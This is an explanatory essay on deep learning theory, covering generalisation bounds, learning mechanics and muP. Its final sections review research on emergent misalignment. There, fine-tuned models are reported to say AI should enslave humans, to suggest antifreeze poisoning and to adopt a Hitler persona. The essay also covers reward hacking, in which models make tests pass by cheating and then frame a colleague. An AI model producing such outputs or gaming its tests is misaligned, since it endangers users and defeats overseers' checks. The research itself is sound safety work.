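V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and log V is the loss from guessing uniformly among them. Σ measures how much the loss varies from one token to another. The term √(2C) is the loss added by smoothing, which means mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions so that no single token can produce an unlimited loss. The quantisation gap is the increase in loss from storing the weights at only b bits each.

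Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000, so log V is about 11. At three bits per weight, C is about 1/9. They take both Σ and the quantisation gap to be about 1/10. The four terms come to

11/9 + 1/30 + 1.4/3 + 1/10 ≈ 1.8 nats per token

A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, as in the cat example. The training loss here is about 2 nats, and the guarantee is that the loss on new tokens will be below about 3.8, compared with 11 for uniform guessing. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing blindly among 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats is like choosing among 45. The guarantee rules out a model that has merely memorised its text. But it is very loose, because the actual gap between training and test loss for language models trained in this way is tiny.

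### Why the bound tightens with scale

Since the ratio of weights to tokens stays at 1/20, C doesn't grow with the model. Σ shrinks as the model grows, and Finzi and colleagues fit it with 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54), which gives about 0.75 for 70 million weights and 0.3 for several billion. Larger models also lose less when their weights are rounded, so the quantisation gap shrinks too. However, the two terms that shrink make up only a fraction of a nat. At the four bits per weight used in the measurements, the two largest terms stay fixed at about 1.5 and 0.5 nats. The researchers dropped the largest model, with 12 billion weights, from the evaluation because rounding its weights didn't work properly, so the measured trend doesn't include it.

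They also argue that C itself should fall. Imagine sending the training text to someone who starts with an identical untrained model. You encode each token using the current model's predictions, and then you both train your models on it. The receiver ends up with both the text and the trained model. The information in the model is therefore at most the length of the message minus the length the text would have had if encoded with the final model. By this measure, the information in the Pythia models grew roughly as the square root of their size, so larger models contained less of it per training token. For the sizes they tested, this gives a worse bound than counting bits per weight. The two bounds cross at around 20 or 30 billion weights.

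### What a certificate leaves out

A model's bound can be calculated only after training. If the model's file is small and its training error low, the bound certifies that it generalises, but doesn't explain why training produced a compressible model when a memorising one would have fitted equally well. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". The polynomial fit favours simplicity because Wilson wrote that preference into the penalty, but nobody writes such a penalty into a neural network.

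Wilson doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood. He calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions, and he offers a partial answer. Some solutions are flat, which means the weights can shift a fair amount without raising the loss much. These solutions compress well because their weights can be stored imprecisely. As a network gains weights, flat solutions take up a growing share of the possible settings, so training is more likely to land on one.

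Ebtekar and colleagues' objection also applies here: a ranking by simplicity helps only if it happens to suit the problem. Wilson replies that real-world data tend to have short descriptions, as do the functions that networks favour. This seems plausible, and it would explain why one design now works for text, images and much else. But it is a claim about the world, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

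The guarantee also holds only for data from the same source as the training data, however small the file is. Wilson points out that researchers have used networks trained on one problem to get non-vacuous bounds for quite different problems. That is impressive, but the formula still needs the training error on examples from the new problem. The bound for language models is narrower still. It covers only the next token after passages taken from the training text, so it doesn't apply when a model writes a long answer and is continuing its own words.

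### Does the preference come from gradient descent?

If flat, simple solutions take up most of the space, the training method should hardly matter, because any procedure that found a network that fits the data would probably find one that generalises well. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis, and it would fill much of the gap in Wilson's account. It also agrees well with PAC-Bayes. If a fraction p of random networks fits the data, then KL(Q‖P) for the group that fits is log 1/p.

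Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) with a deliberately crude procedure called guess and check. They drew all of a network's weights at random and kept the network only if it classified every training example correctly. With very small training sets, the networks they kept did about as well on test data as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Wilson relies on this result when he writes that the optimiser is not likely to play a major role.

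Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with Chiang and colleagues' comparison of gradient descent and random drawing. They trained small image networks to tell handwritten zeros from sevens using 16 examples, and for each method collected 2,000 networks that fit those examples. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, gradient descent averaged 83.6% on test images and random drawing 82.8%. But those starting weights were unusually large. The loss of such a network is close to zero as soon as it gets every training example right, so the adjustments almost stop while the boundary between the classes is still too close to some of the examples. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Random drawing did not improve, because rescaling a layer of one of these networks doesn't change its answers.

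Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from randomly drawn networks that already fitted the data perfectly, and it nearly always made them generalise better. So gradient descent has a bias of its own. But the architecture also contributes a lot to generalisation, since a random network that fits 16 images could easily have scored 50%, no better than chance, on the rest. Wilson's more careful claim, that the optimiser's biases are not *necessary* for "respectable" generalisation, holds if 83% counts as respectable.

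The findings on network size are harder to reconcile. When Peleg and Hein made the layers wider, gradient descent improved and random drawing stayed about the same. When they added layers, random drawing got worse, and gradient descent either got worse or stayed level. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) reached different conclusions for a simpler problem that they could analyse mathematically. The task is to recover a table of numbers from partial information by representing it as the product of several matrices. They proved that the performance of random drawing falls to chance as the matrices get wider, but approaches perfection as more matrices are added. Gradient descent does well in both cases.

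Both results have an intuitive explanation. In a product of very wide random matrices, the entries behave like independent random numbers, so matching the known entries gives no information about the others. A product of very many random matrices tends towards a single pattern repeated at different strengths, which is the kind of simple table the method is supposed to find. But depth helped random drawing in the theory and hurt it in the image experiments, so it isn't safe to assume that either result holds for networks in general.

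In October 2026, Madhow and Wang gave the most general theorem in favour of the architecture. It concerns a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. If some smaller network, of width w and depth d, explains the data, then the large network's error rate is at most about w·d·W·D/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For example, if the large network is 1,000 units wide and ten layers deep, and a network ten units wide and two layers deep can explain the data, the bound is about 200,000/n. With two million examples that is 10%, even though the large network has roughly ten million weights.

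The proof embeds the small network in the large one. Ten units in each layer copy the small network, and the other 990 are set to always output zero. The weights leading out of those 990 units, which make up 99% of the weights in each layer after the first, then have no effect and can take any value. Every small solution therefore corresponds to an enormous volume of large networks that behave in nearly the same way. With enough data, this volume is far larger than that of the networks that fit the data but generalise badly.

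Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets with some corrupted labels, but the guarantee weakens quickly as corruption increases. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is at least about W·ε, where W is the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is therefore vacuous unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is corrupted. The theorem also assumes that a small network explaining the data exists, so it too depends on the world being simple in a way that a small network can capture.

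They describe uniform random drawing as an unrealistic learning rule, chosen to isolate the architecture's contribution. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of examples, which is why the image experiments stopped at a few dozen examples. Nobody can run the comparison that would show how much gradient descent adds in networks trained on millions of examples.

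## The view that a theory of the training process is emerging

Wilson's account explains why a simple network does well on new data, but not why training finds a simple network. Simon and colleagues think that explaining this requires studying training closely. In an April 2026 paper, they argue that a theory of training is emerging and propose to call it "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects. In this analogy, the network's weights are the objects and the slope of the loss is the force.

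A generalisation bound covers the worst case, whereas Simon and colleagues want to predict accurately what typically happens. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking any of its molecules. Learning mechanics would similarly predict summary quantities, such as the loss, without tracking most individual weights. Its proponents expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple theory of the networks people use.

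Proponents of this view offer five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become simple when they are infinitely large. Some measurements on real networks follow simple formulas, including the scaling laws that relate loss to model size, data and computing power. Theorists have also worked out how certain training settings should change together. Finally, networks with different designs often end up similar. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

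One of the simple formulas concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. When researchers train a network on all its data at once with step size η, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. In a simple bowl with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so if h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. In a real network, the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which keeps training from diverging. Researchers saw this in experiments before they could explain it, and they still have no quantitative account of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

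### Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns first

A deep linear network is a network without the nonlinear operations between its layers:

f(x) = W_L · … · W₂ · W₁ · x

Each W is a table of weights. The product of these tables is another table, so the network can't represent anything a single layer couldn't. But it learns differently because the layers multiply one another.

The smallest case has two layers with one weight each, a and b, and should learn to multiply its input by a number s. Suppose both weights start at the same small value and training takes tiny steps to reduce the squared error. The product u = ab then grows at the rate

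du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and levels off near s. If u starts at 0.001, it reaches half of s at time 0.46 for a strong pattern (s = 10) and at time 3.45 for a weak one (s = 1). When the network has half learned the strong pattern, it has learned only about 0.25% of the weak one. A single layer starting from zero would learn both at the same relative rate and reach the halfway point at time 0.69.

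Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger deep linear networks split into independent patterns that behave like this. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, and s measures how strongly the data connect them. The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and starting weights that already line up with the task. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complicated ones. This may help them generalise, since strong patterns are more likely to be real and weak ones to be noise, but Simon and colleagues call that benefit a hypothesis.

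### The linearised network and its kernel

Another way to simplify a network is to keep its nonlinear operations but assume that training barely moves the weights. The output then changes in proportion to the change in the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the starting weights, and ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output on photograph x would change if each weight increased slightly. Everything about training now depends on the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which compares two photographs:

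K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Suppose K(x′, x′) is 2 and K(x, x′) is 1. A training step that raises the output on x′ by one unit will then raise the output on x by half a unit. The kernel therefore measures how far a lesson from one photograph carries over to another. With squared loss and tiny steps, training until the errors vanish gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · (y − f₀(X))

where X is the set of training photographs, y their labels and f₀ the untrained network. Nobody has to run the training to find out where it ends.

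The kernel also determines how fast the network learns. It divides the error into patterns, and each pattern shrinks at its own rate λ, so by time t the network has removed a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of that pattern. At time 5, a pattern with a rate of 1 is over 99% learned, while a pattern with a rate of 0.01 is about 5% learned. Targets that consist mostly of slow patterns need more examples than those that consist mostly of fast ones. Given the kernel, the target and the distribution of the inputs, theorists can calculate the average test error in advance, and experiments on such networks agree closely with the calculation. On realistic data, the fast patterns tend to be simple functions that generalise. Wilson's account lacks this kind of explanation.

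The kernel depends only on the starting weights, so a linearised network keeps its initial random features and only learns how to combine them, whereas a real image network learns to detect edges, shapes and faces. The theory therefore often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a theorem about this regime may explain why training converges without explaining how features form. The kernel still has uses. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes it as a diagnostic tool, for example in studies of transfer learning, and some evidence suggests that a language model stays close to linear during fine-tuning.

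### Lazy and rich training

Whether a very wide network learns features depends on how its output is scaled. In a network with one hidden layer of N units, the units' contributions are added together to give the output. If the designer divides the sum by √N, each weight needs to move only about 1/√N. With 10,000 units that is 0.01, too little to change any unit's behaviour noticeably, but together the changes alter the output a great deal. This is the "lazy" regime, in which the kernel formulas hold. If the designer divides by N instead, the weights have to move by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network widens, so the hidden units change during training. Theorists call this the "rich" regime.

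Networks of ordinary size show the same split. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the 200 units' weights grow and gather around the three directions the smaller network uses. With a multiplier of 30, the loss still falls, but the weights hardly move.

This analysis led to the programme's best-known practical result. Training a network requires choosing settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, or step size. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and trying many values on a large model is expensive. Greg Yang and Edward Hu wrote each setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, and asked which powers keep training from blowing up or stalling as the width goes to infinity. They found that every workable choice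 leads either to a limit in which features stay fixed during training or to one in which they evolve, called the maximal update parameterisation, or muP.

Under muP, the best learning rate should approach a fixed value as networks get wider, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. In tests on language models of various widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual scaling but stayed nearly constant under muP. However, the proof concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the best learning rate already stabilises in networks of practical size.

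### Singular learning theory

A rival programme, singular learning theory, was developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and starts from the flat directions in the loss. The introductory essay *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theory makes the wrong assumptions and takes the wrong limits, and that a useful successor will probably build on Watanabe's framework.

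Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is just a², then b is a flat direction, and the settings form a strip with an area of 0.04, more than a hundred times larger. As the permitted loss ε shrinks, the area shrinks in proportion to ε in the first case and to √ε in the second. The power of ε, here 1 or ½, is called the learning coefficient, and it replaces the number of weights as the measure of complexity.

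A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights and shifts it towards those that fit the data. With n examples, the probability concentrates in regions where n times the loss plus the learning coefficient times ln n is small. Flat directions, along which changing the weights barely affects the loss, lower the learning coefficient, so a huge network with enough of them can behave like a simple one.

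But developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path from one starting point and doesn't compare volumes. Peleg and Hein found in experiments that this makes a difference. One defender of singular learning theory, commenting on Chan's post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, accepted that the theory doesn't explain why gradient descent generalises. He values it for showing that Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalise badly, and he expects the volumes to govern much of what gradient descent does. Another commenter objected that the theory shows that networks strongly favour some solutions, but not that these solutions are good. Commenters also disagreed over whether formulas that become accurate as the number of training examples grows can describe networks with far more weights than examples.

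### Two more ambitious theories

Two papers from May 2026 claim to explain generalisation in networks that do learn features.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, let the tangent kernel change during training and add up its effects. They divide the possible patterns of training error into a "signal channel", which training reduces, and a "reservoir", which it leaves unchanged. They prove that errors in the reservoir can't affect any test prediction, because an error can do so only by changing the weights, and these errors never change them. The proof covers any network whose outputs vary smoothly with its weights, provided the loss is convex in the outputs and the training steps are infinitely small. However, with squared loss, a network that has fitted every wrong label exactly has no error left in the reservoir, so the reservoir can't explain why such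 a network still generalises.

For noise that the network does fit, Litman and Guo compare how different influences on the weights build up. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps. Chance differences between batches push in varying directions, so their effect grows only with the square root of that number. Over 10,000 steps, pushes of equal size would add up to 10,000 times a single push in the first case and about 100 times in the second. But a network usually sees the same wrong labels many times, and those pushes don't cancel. To handle these repeated pushes, the theorem assumes that replacing a couple of training examples would barely change the average push in the noisy directions, which comes close to assuming that the network isn't memorising.

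They also prove that, under squared loss, the change in a network's training outputs exactly determines the change in its test outputs, however much the kernel changes. In an experiment where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, the calculated and actual test changes had a correlation of 0.991. However, the calculation needs the test inputs and a record of the whole training run, so it reconstructs the test changes after training rather than forecasting them. The exact result also doesn't cover the logarithmic loss that developers use to train language models.

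The most useful part may be a new training rule, which updates a weight only if the average push on it from the training examples is large compared with how much the examples disagree. In a batch of 101 examples, the average must exceed a tenth of the standard deviation. Litman and Guo tried this on a small transformer (the design behind most language models) learning division in arithmetic that wraps around at 97. Such networks show "grokking", meaning they fit their training examples long before they do well on others. With the new rule, the network reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard method. The rule also raised the accuracy of a language model with half a billion weights from 56.6% to 64.1% when it learned from preference data with 30% of the preferences reversed.

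A follow-up paper, *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026), sets a limit on theories of this type. It proves that no formula based only on quantities such as the training loss, the size of the weights and the training kernel can determine test performance for every source of test data. In the paper's example, a linear model always gives opposite answers to two test points that have the same correct label, so it gets one right and the other wrong throughout a single training run.

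Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, return to worst-case guarantees, but base them on the features the network has learned. They study fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound is

generalisation gap ≤ √( (1/n) · Σ (d_l + d_(l−1)) · r_l )

where the sum runs over the layers, d_l is the width of layer l, and r_l is roughly the number of directions in which the features entering that layer vary. In their widest network, one layer of 4,096 units had features that varied in only about 12 directions. Where both widths are 4,096, such a layer contributes about 98,000 to the sum, although it has nearly 17 million weights.

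The version that Li and Xu prove without further conditions depends on how the features behave over all possible data, which nobody can observe. A second version uses only the training data, but requires the important directions in the training sample to match those in the wider population closely enough. They leave open the problem of showing when this holds.

Their measurements are mixed. On handwritten digits, their complexity measure fell from 64 million to 48 million as the network grew from 6 million to 115 million weights, whereas VC dimension rose. But the generalisation gap stayed at around two percentage points with no clear trend. On CIFAR-10, the measure and the gap both fell overall as networks got deeper, but those were convolutional networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. The bound is also still vacuous. With 60,000 training digits and a complexity of 48 million, it limits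 the gap only to about 2,800 percentage points, and the best CIFAR-10 result limits it to about 720.

### Has the theory predicted anything new?

Chan reviewed Simon and colleagues' paper in *Quick Paper Review* and found the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. He thinks the field has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. He considers muP the notable exception, but points out that people can also derive such rules from experiments or simple toy models. Engineers had told him that the academic theories weren't useful for large language models. He also thinks the paper's title is too broad, because learning mechanics doesn't try to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned.

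Simon and colleagues had anticipated several of these objections. They answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by saying that deep learning's success is recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. They agree that a full theory of language models is far off, but think theories of small parts can be useful sooner. Their examples are muP, new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. As for what a model's behaviour means, they compare their work to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of behaviour to psychology, and they expect all three to be necessary.

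One commenter on Chan's review concluded instead that if sophisticated theories of learning can't explain the best models, the missing complexity probably lies in the data. Chan replied that the older theory's problem had never been a lack of sophistication. He thought much simpler toy models of how networks store features had been more productive, since at least one leading company used techniques derived from them.

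Three days after the review, he partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had associated infinite-width theory mainly with the lazy regime, which he considered an elegant but wrong account of how networks learn, and had credited muP to Yang's individual brilliance. When he reread the literature, he found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals pass through untrained networks. He therefore credits the field with at least one tradition that has made cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that were later confirmed. He still considers a theory of why overparameterised networks generalise "far from established", and doesn't think this work resolves the puzzles that Zhang and Nagarajan and their colleagues raised.

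This view seems about right. muP counts as a prediction even though someone could also have found it by trial and error, because the theory implied that the best learning rate would stay the same under a non-standard scaling, and it did. Litman and Guo's training rule is a more recent success, though so far only on small models. But muP predicts a good setting for training and doesn't predict how well the trained network will do on new data. The kernel theory does predict test error, but only for networks that don't learn features.

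For networks that do, a good test would be to predict how quickly the loss falls as models and data grow. To find this rate, developers currently have to train a series of models and fit a curve to the results. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can reliably calculate the curve's slope beforehand from the data and the network's design. They list this among ten problems they expect learning mechanics to solve within a decade.

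## Whether anyone can predict how a trained model behaves in new situations

Even a theory that could calculate that slope would only predict the loss on text from the same source as the training text. Developers also need to know how a model will act on requests unlike anything in training. Some of the best evidence for sceptics of deep learning theory is that small changes to a model's training have repeatedly had effects that surprised the people who made them. Their opponents can reply that researchers now have partial theories of these effects, and that some of those theories have passed tests.

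### What the training data leave open

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. A model that always answers in Spanish capitals would fit these examples perfectly, and so would one that does so only for maths and otherwise writes ordinary English. Both would also get a perfect score on held-out questions from the same collection, so telling them apart requires asking about something other than maths. When the team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the examples, the model also used Spanish and capitals in general conversation.

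D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its usual name. Underspecification explains why a guarantee for one source doesn't extend to another. Suppose two functions agree on every possible example from the training source but disagree on 80% of the examples from a second source. If one of them is right about the second source, the other is wrong on 80% of it, and the training data don't show which one is right. So no guarantee based on those data alone can put either function's error on the second source below 80%. A theory of behaviour in new situations therefore has to go beyond generalisation bounds and predict which function training will produce, out of the many that fit the data, and what that function does elsewhere.

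### Insecure code and harmful advice

The best-known surprise came in February 2025 from Jan Betley and colleagues, who found it by accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they were studying whether language models can describe their own tendencies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset, in this case 6,000 examples. Each example paired a routine programming request with code that had a security flaw, and none of the examples pointed out the flaw.

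The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. It also rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, so the researchers began asking it about other things. It answered that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband give him muffins containing antifreeze. On selected questions, 20% of its answers were clearly malicious, and on a larger set 5.9% were. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

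The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control experiments. In one, the researchers kept the same requests but trained the model on secure code. In the other, they kept the insecure code but had users request it for educational purposes. Neither model became misaligned on the team's tests, so insecure code alone was not enough, and the apparent purpose of the code mattered too. The model that did become misaligned had not simply lost its safety training. It refused dangerous requests far more often than "jailbroken" models, which people have fine-tuned to comply with them, but it did worse than those models on several other tests, including open-ended questions.

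Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", particularly the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Surprise ratings are weaker evidence than recorded forecasts, but these suggest that the field's working theories didn't imply the results.

In late 2025, a follow-up on "weird generalization" showed that the individual training examples can be harmless. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses its dataset, which mixes about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions ask for the same unusual answer format. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset behaved normally unless a request asked for that format. When one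 did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

Researchers had built both of these datasets to be peculiar. A November 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined reward hacking in more realistic training. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by cheating, for instance by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. The researchers first told their models about some possible cheats, either in the instructions or through specially written documents. Models that then learned to cheat on Anthropic's own coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

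Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study with models that anyone can download. They reproduced the cheating easily but had more trouble reproducing the misalignment. When models learned about the cheats from documents, both sizes of a model called Olmo began to cheat, and their overall misalignment scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of that came from a single test of whether a model would frame a colleague, which the smaller Olmo failed 65% of the time in one training run and 39% in another. The two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from the documents. In two of the four models, the documents raised misalignment before any cheating had taken place, which Anthropic had not found.

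### Nobody can yet say which models will be affected

Many teams have reproduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice produces more of it than fine-tuning on insecure code, with rates of up to 40%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between 17% and 35% across several models and subjects, and very few misaligned answers after fine-tuning on good examples.

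Studies disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible to becoming misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 models and found that they were. Models with over 200 billion weights consistently became misaligned, and those with under 70 billion did not. But Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size, and the most susceptible of their eight models had only 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets and measured the rise in eight kinds of misbehaviour as a fraction of the largest rise possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

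Both extremes may have mundane explanations. Ministral also lost some general ability, which can look like misbehaviour, and the fine-tuning method may have left too much of Qwen's unusual design unchanged. After fine-tuning on the original insecure-code dataset, the eight models scored an average of 0.00 on the original eight questions but gave more discriminatory answers, so a team relying on those questions alone would have missed the change.

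How a model responds to fine-tuning also depends on its earlier training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, so the fine-tuning data alone can't explain the direction of the change. The data can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), most of the apparent recovery of misaligned models after just a few good examples came from a difference in the length of the answers.

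### Explanations from inside the network

A few months after Betley's discovery, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) offered an explanation. The researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks the activity down into about two million simpler features. One feature that was more active in the misaligned models is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning this feature up in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and turning it down in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

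On their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad medical advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the malicious character, including its other behaviour. This is plausible, and the interventions show that the feature helps cause the effect. But Wang's team looked for the feature when they already had the misaligned models, so they explained the result after the fact.

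Their feature also came closer to forecasting misalignment. Its activation had already risen when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, whereas the tests for misalignment first detected it at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer monitoring the feature would have had a warning, but only after training a model, and only if they knew which feature to monitor. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) partly addresses this weakness by identifying the relevant internal directions before any misaligned model exists.

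Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation, that fine-tuning makes the model switch character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test question was from the average for the fine-tuning questions. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If the model had switched character, distance shouldn't matter so much, and they found no such pattern when they used instructions instead of fine-tuning to make a model malicious.

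They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, and misalignment fell by about half on average. In one model, the internal direction associated with misalignment from insecure code had almost nothing in common with the direction from bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model worse.

Distance is useful because anyone can calculate it before training. However, the correlation of −0.73 overstates how well it predicts behaviour, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer of each network, which they could identify only after seeing the results. Distance can also be used to rank questions by risk, but not to predict how many answers will be bad. As Domingues and colleagues point out, supporters of each explanation have used different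 data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet compare the explanations fairly.

### Changing what the examples imply

The educational control suggested a remedy that Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to each fine-tuning example, then leave it out after training. In the maths example, they added "You always speak in Spanish." The model then hardly ever used Spanish in general conversation but still often wrote in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment for three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code.

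Tan's team proposes that the instruction works by making the example less surprising. If the model would already produce Spanish when told to, training on the example does little to change its weights towards producing Spanish everywhere. If so, an instruction should work only if the model already connects it with the trait. The team tested this by teaching a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after this training. This is a proper test of the proposed mechanism, because the result could easily have contradicted it.

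The theory has gaps, though. Telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code can still bring the misalignment back, and Tan's team call this mysterious. Dubiński and colleagues found many more triggers. They inoculated models against the Hitler dataset with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, the models almost never called themselves Hitler. With that instruction they nearly always did, and they often did even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but made others call themselves Hitler 90% of the time, although only the random seed used in training differed between them.

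The 2025 educational control also caused more misalignment than it first appeared to. GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset still gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions resembled the training requests. Mixing good examples into the training data can hide misalignment in the same way. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when researchers asked it to put its answers into a code template.

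It may be possible to predict which instructions bring back a behaviour that inoculation prompting suppressed. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that an instruction tends to do this if it puts the model into an internal state similar to the one during inoculated training, and that this similarity is a better predictor than similarity of wording. The evidence so far is a correlation, for two behaviours in two sizes of one model.

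### Forecasts made before the result

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of prediction in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained models to show one of 24 traits at a time, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how the others changed. They also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast these side effects from a description of the experiment, without access to the results. Its forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.21 to 0.35, depending on which theory they told it to apply. No theory clearly did better than letting Claude use its own judgement.

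Running the same training on other models gave a much better forecast than reasoning did, with a correlation of 0.71. Reasoning by analogy with people was sometimes wrong even about the direction of the change. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests.

In November 2026, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), reported the most encouraging result so far. They fine-tuned models on, for example, unsafe medical advice, and compared the share of unsafe answers to medical questions, p_in, with the share on another subject, such as home repairs, p_out. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line:

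Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 16% of home-repair questions, and a model that gave them to 98% of medical questions would give them to about 50% of home-repair questions. The line was nearly the same for different models and most training settings. When the researchers fitted the line to all but one model and used it to predict the behaviour of the model they had left out, it typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

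Some models didn't fit. For one pair of subjects, one model had a slope of 0.16 while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The larger limitation is that a forecaster must first choose the behaviour and the two subjects, collect results for that pair from earlier models, and then train the new model to find p_in. The method can forecast how far unsafe advice will spread, but it wouldn't have alerted anyone in 2024 that training on insecure code might produce praise for Hitler.

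*From Data to Behavior* (2026) attempts the harder task of forecasting unintended behaviour from the data before any fine-tuning. In one case, the method correctly predicted a sharp increase that simple searches of the data had missed, but it put the rate at 23.2% when the actual rate was 63.4%.

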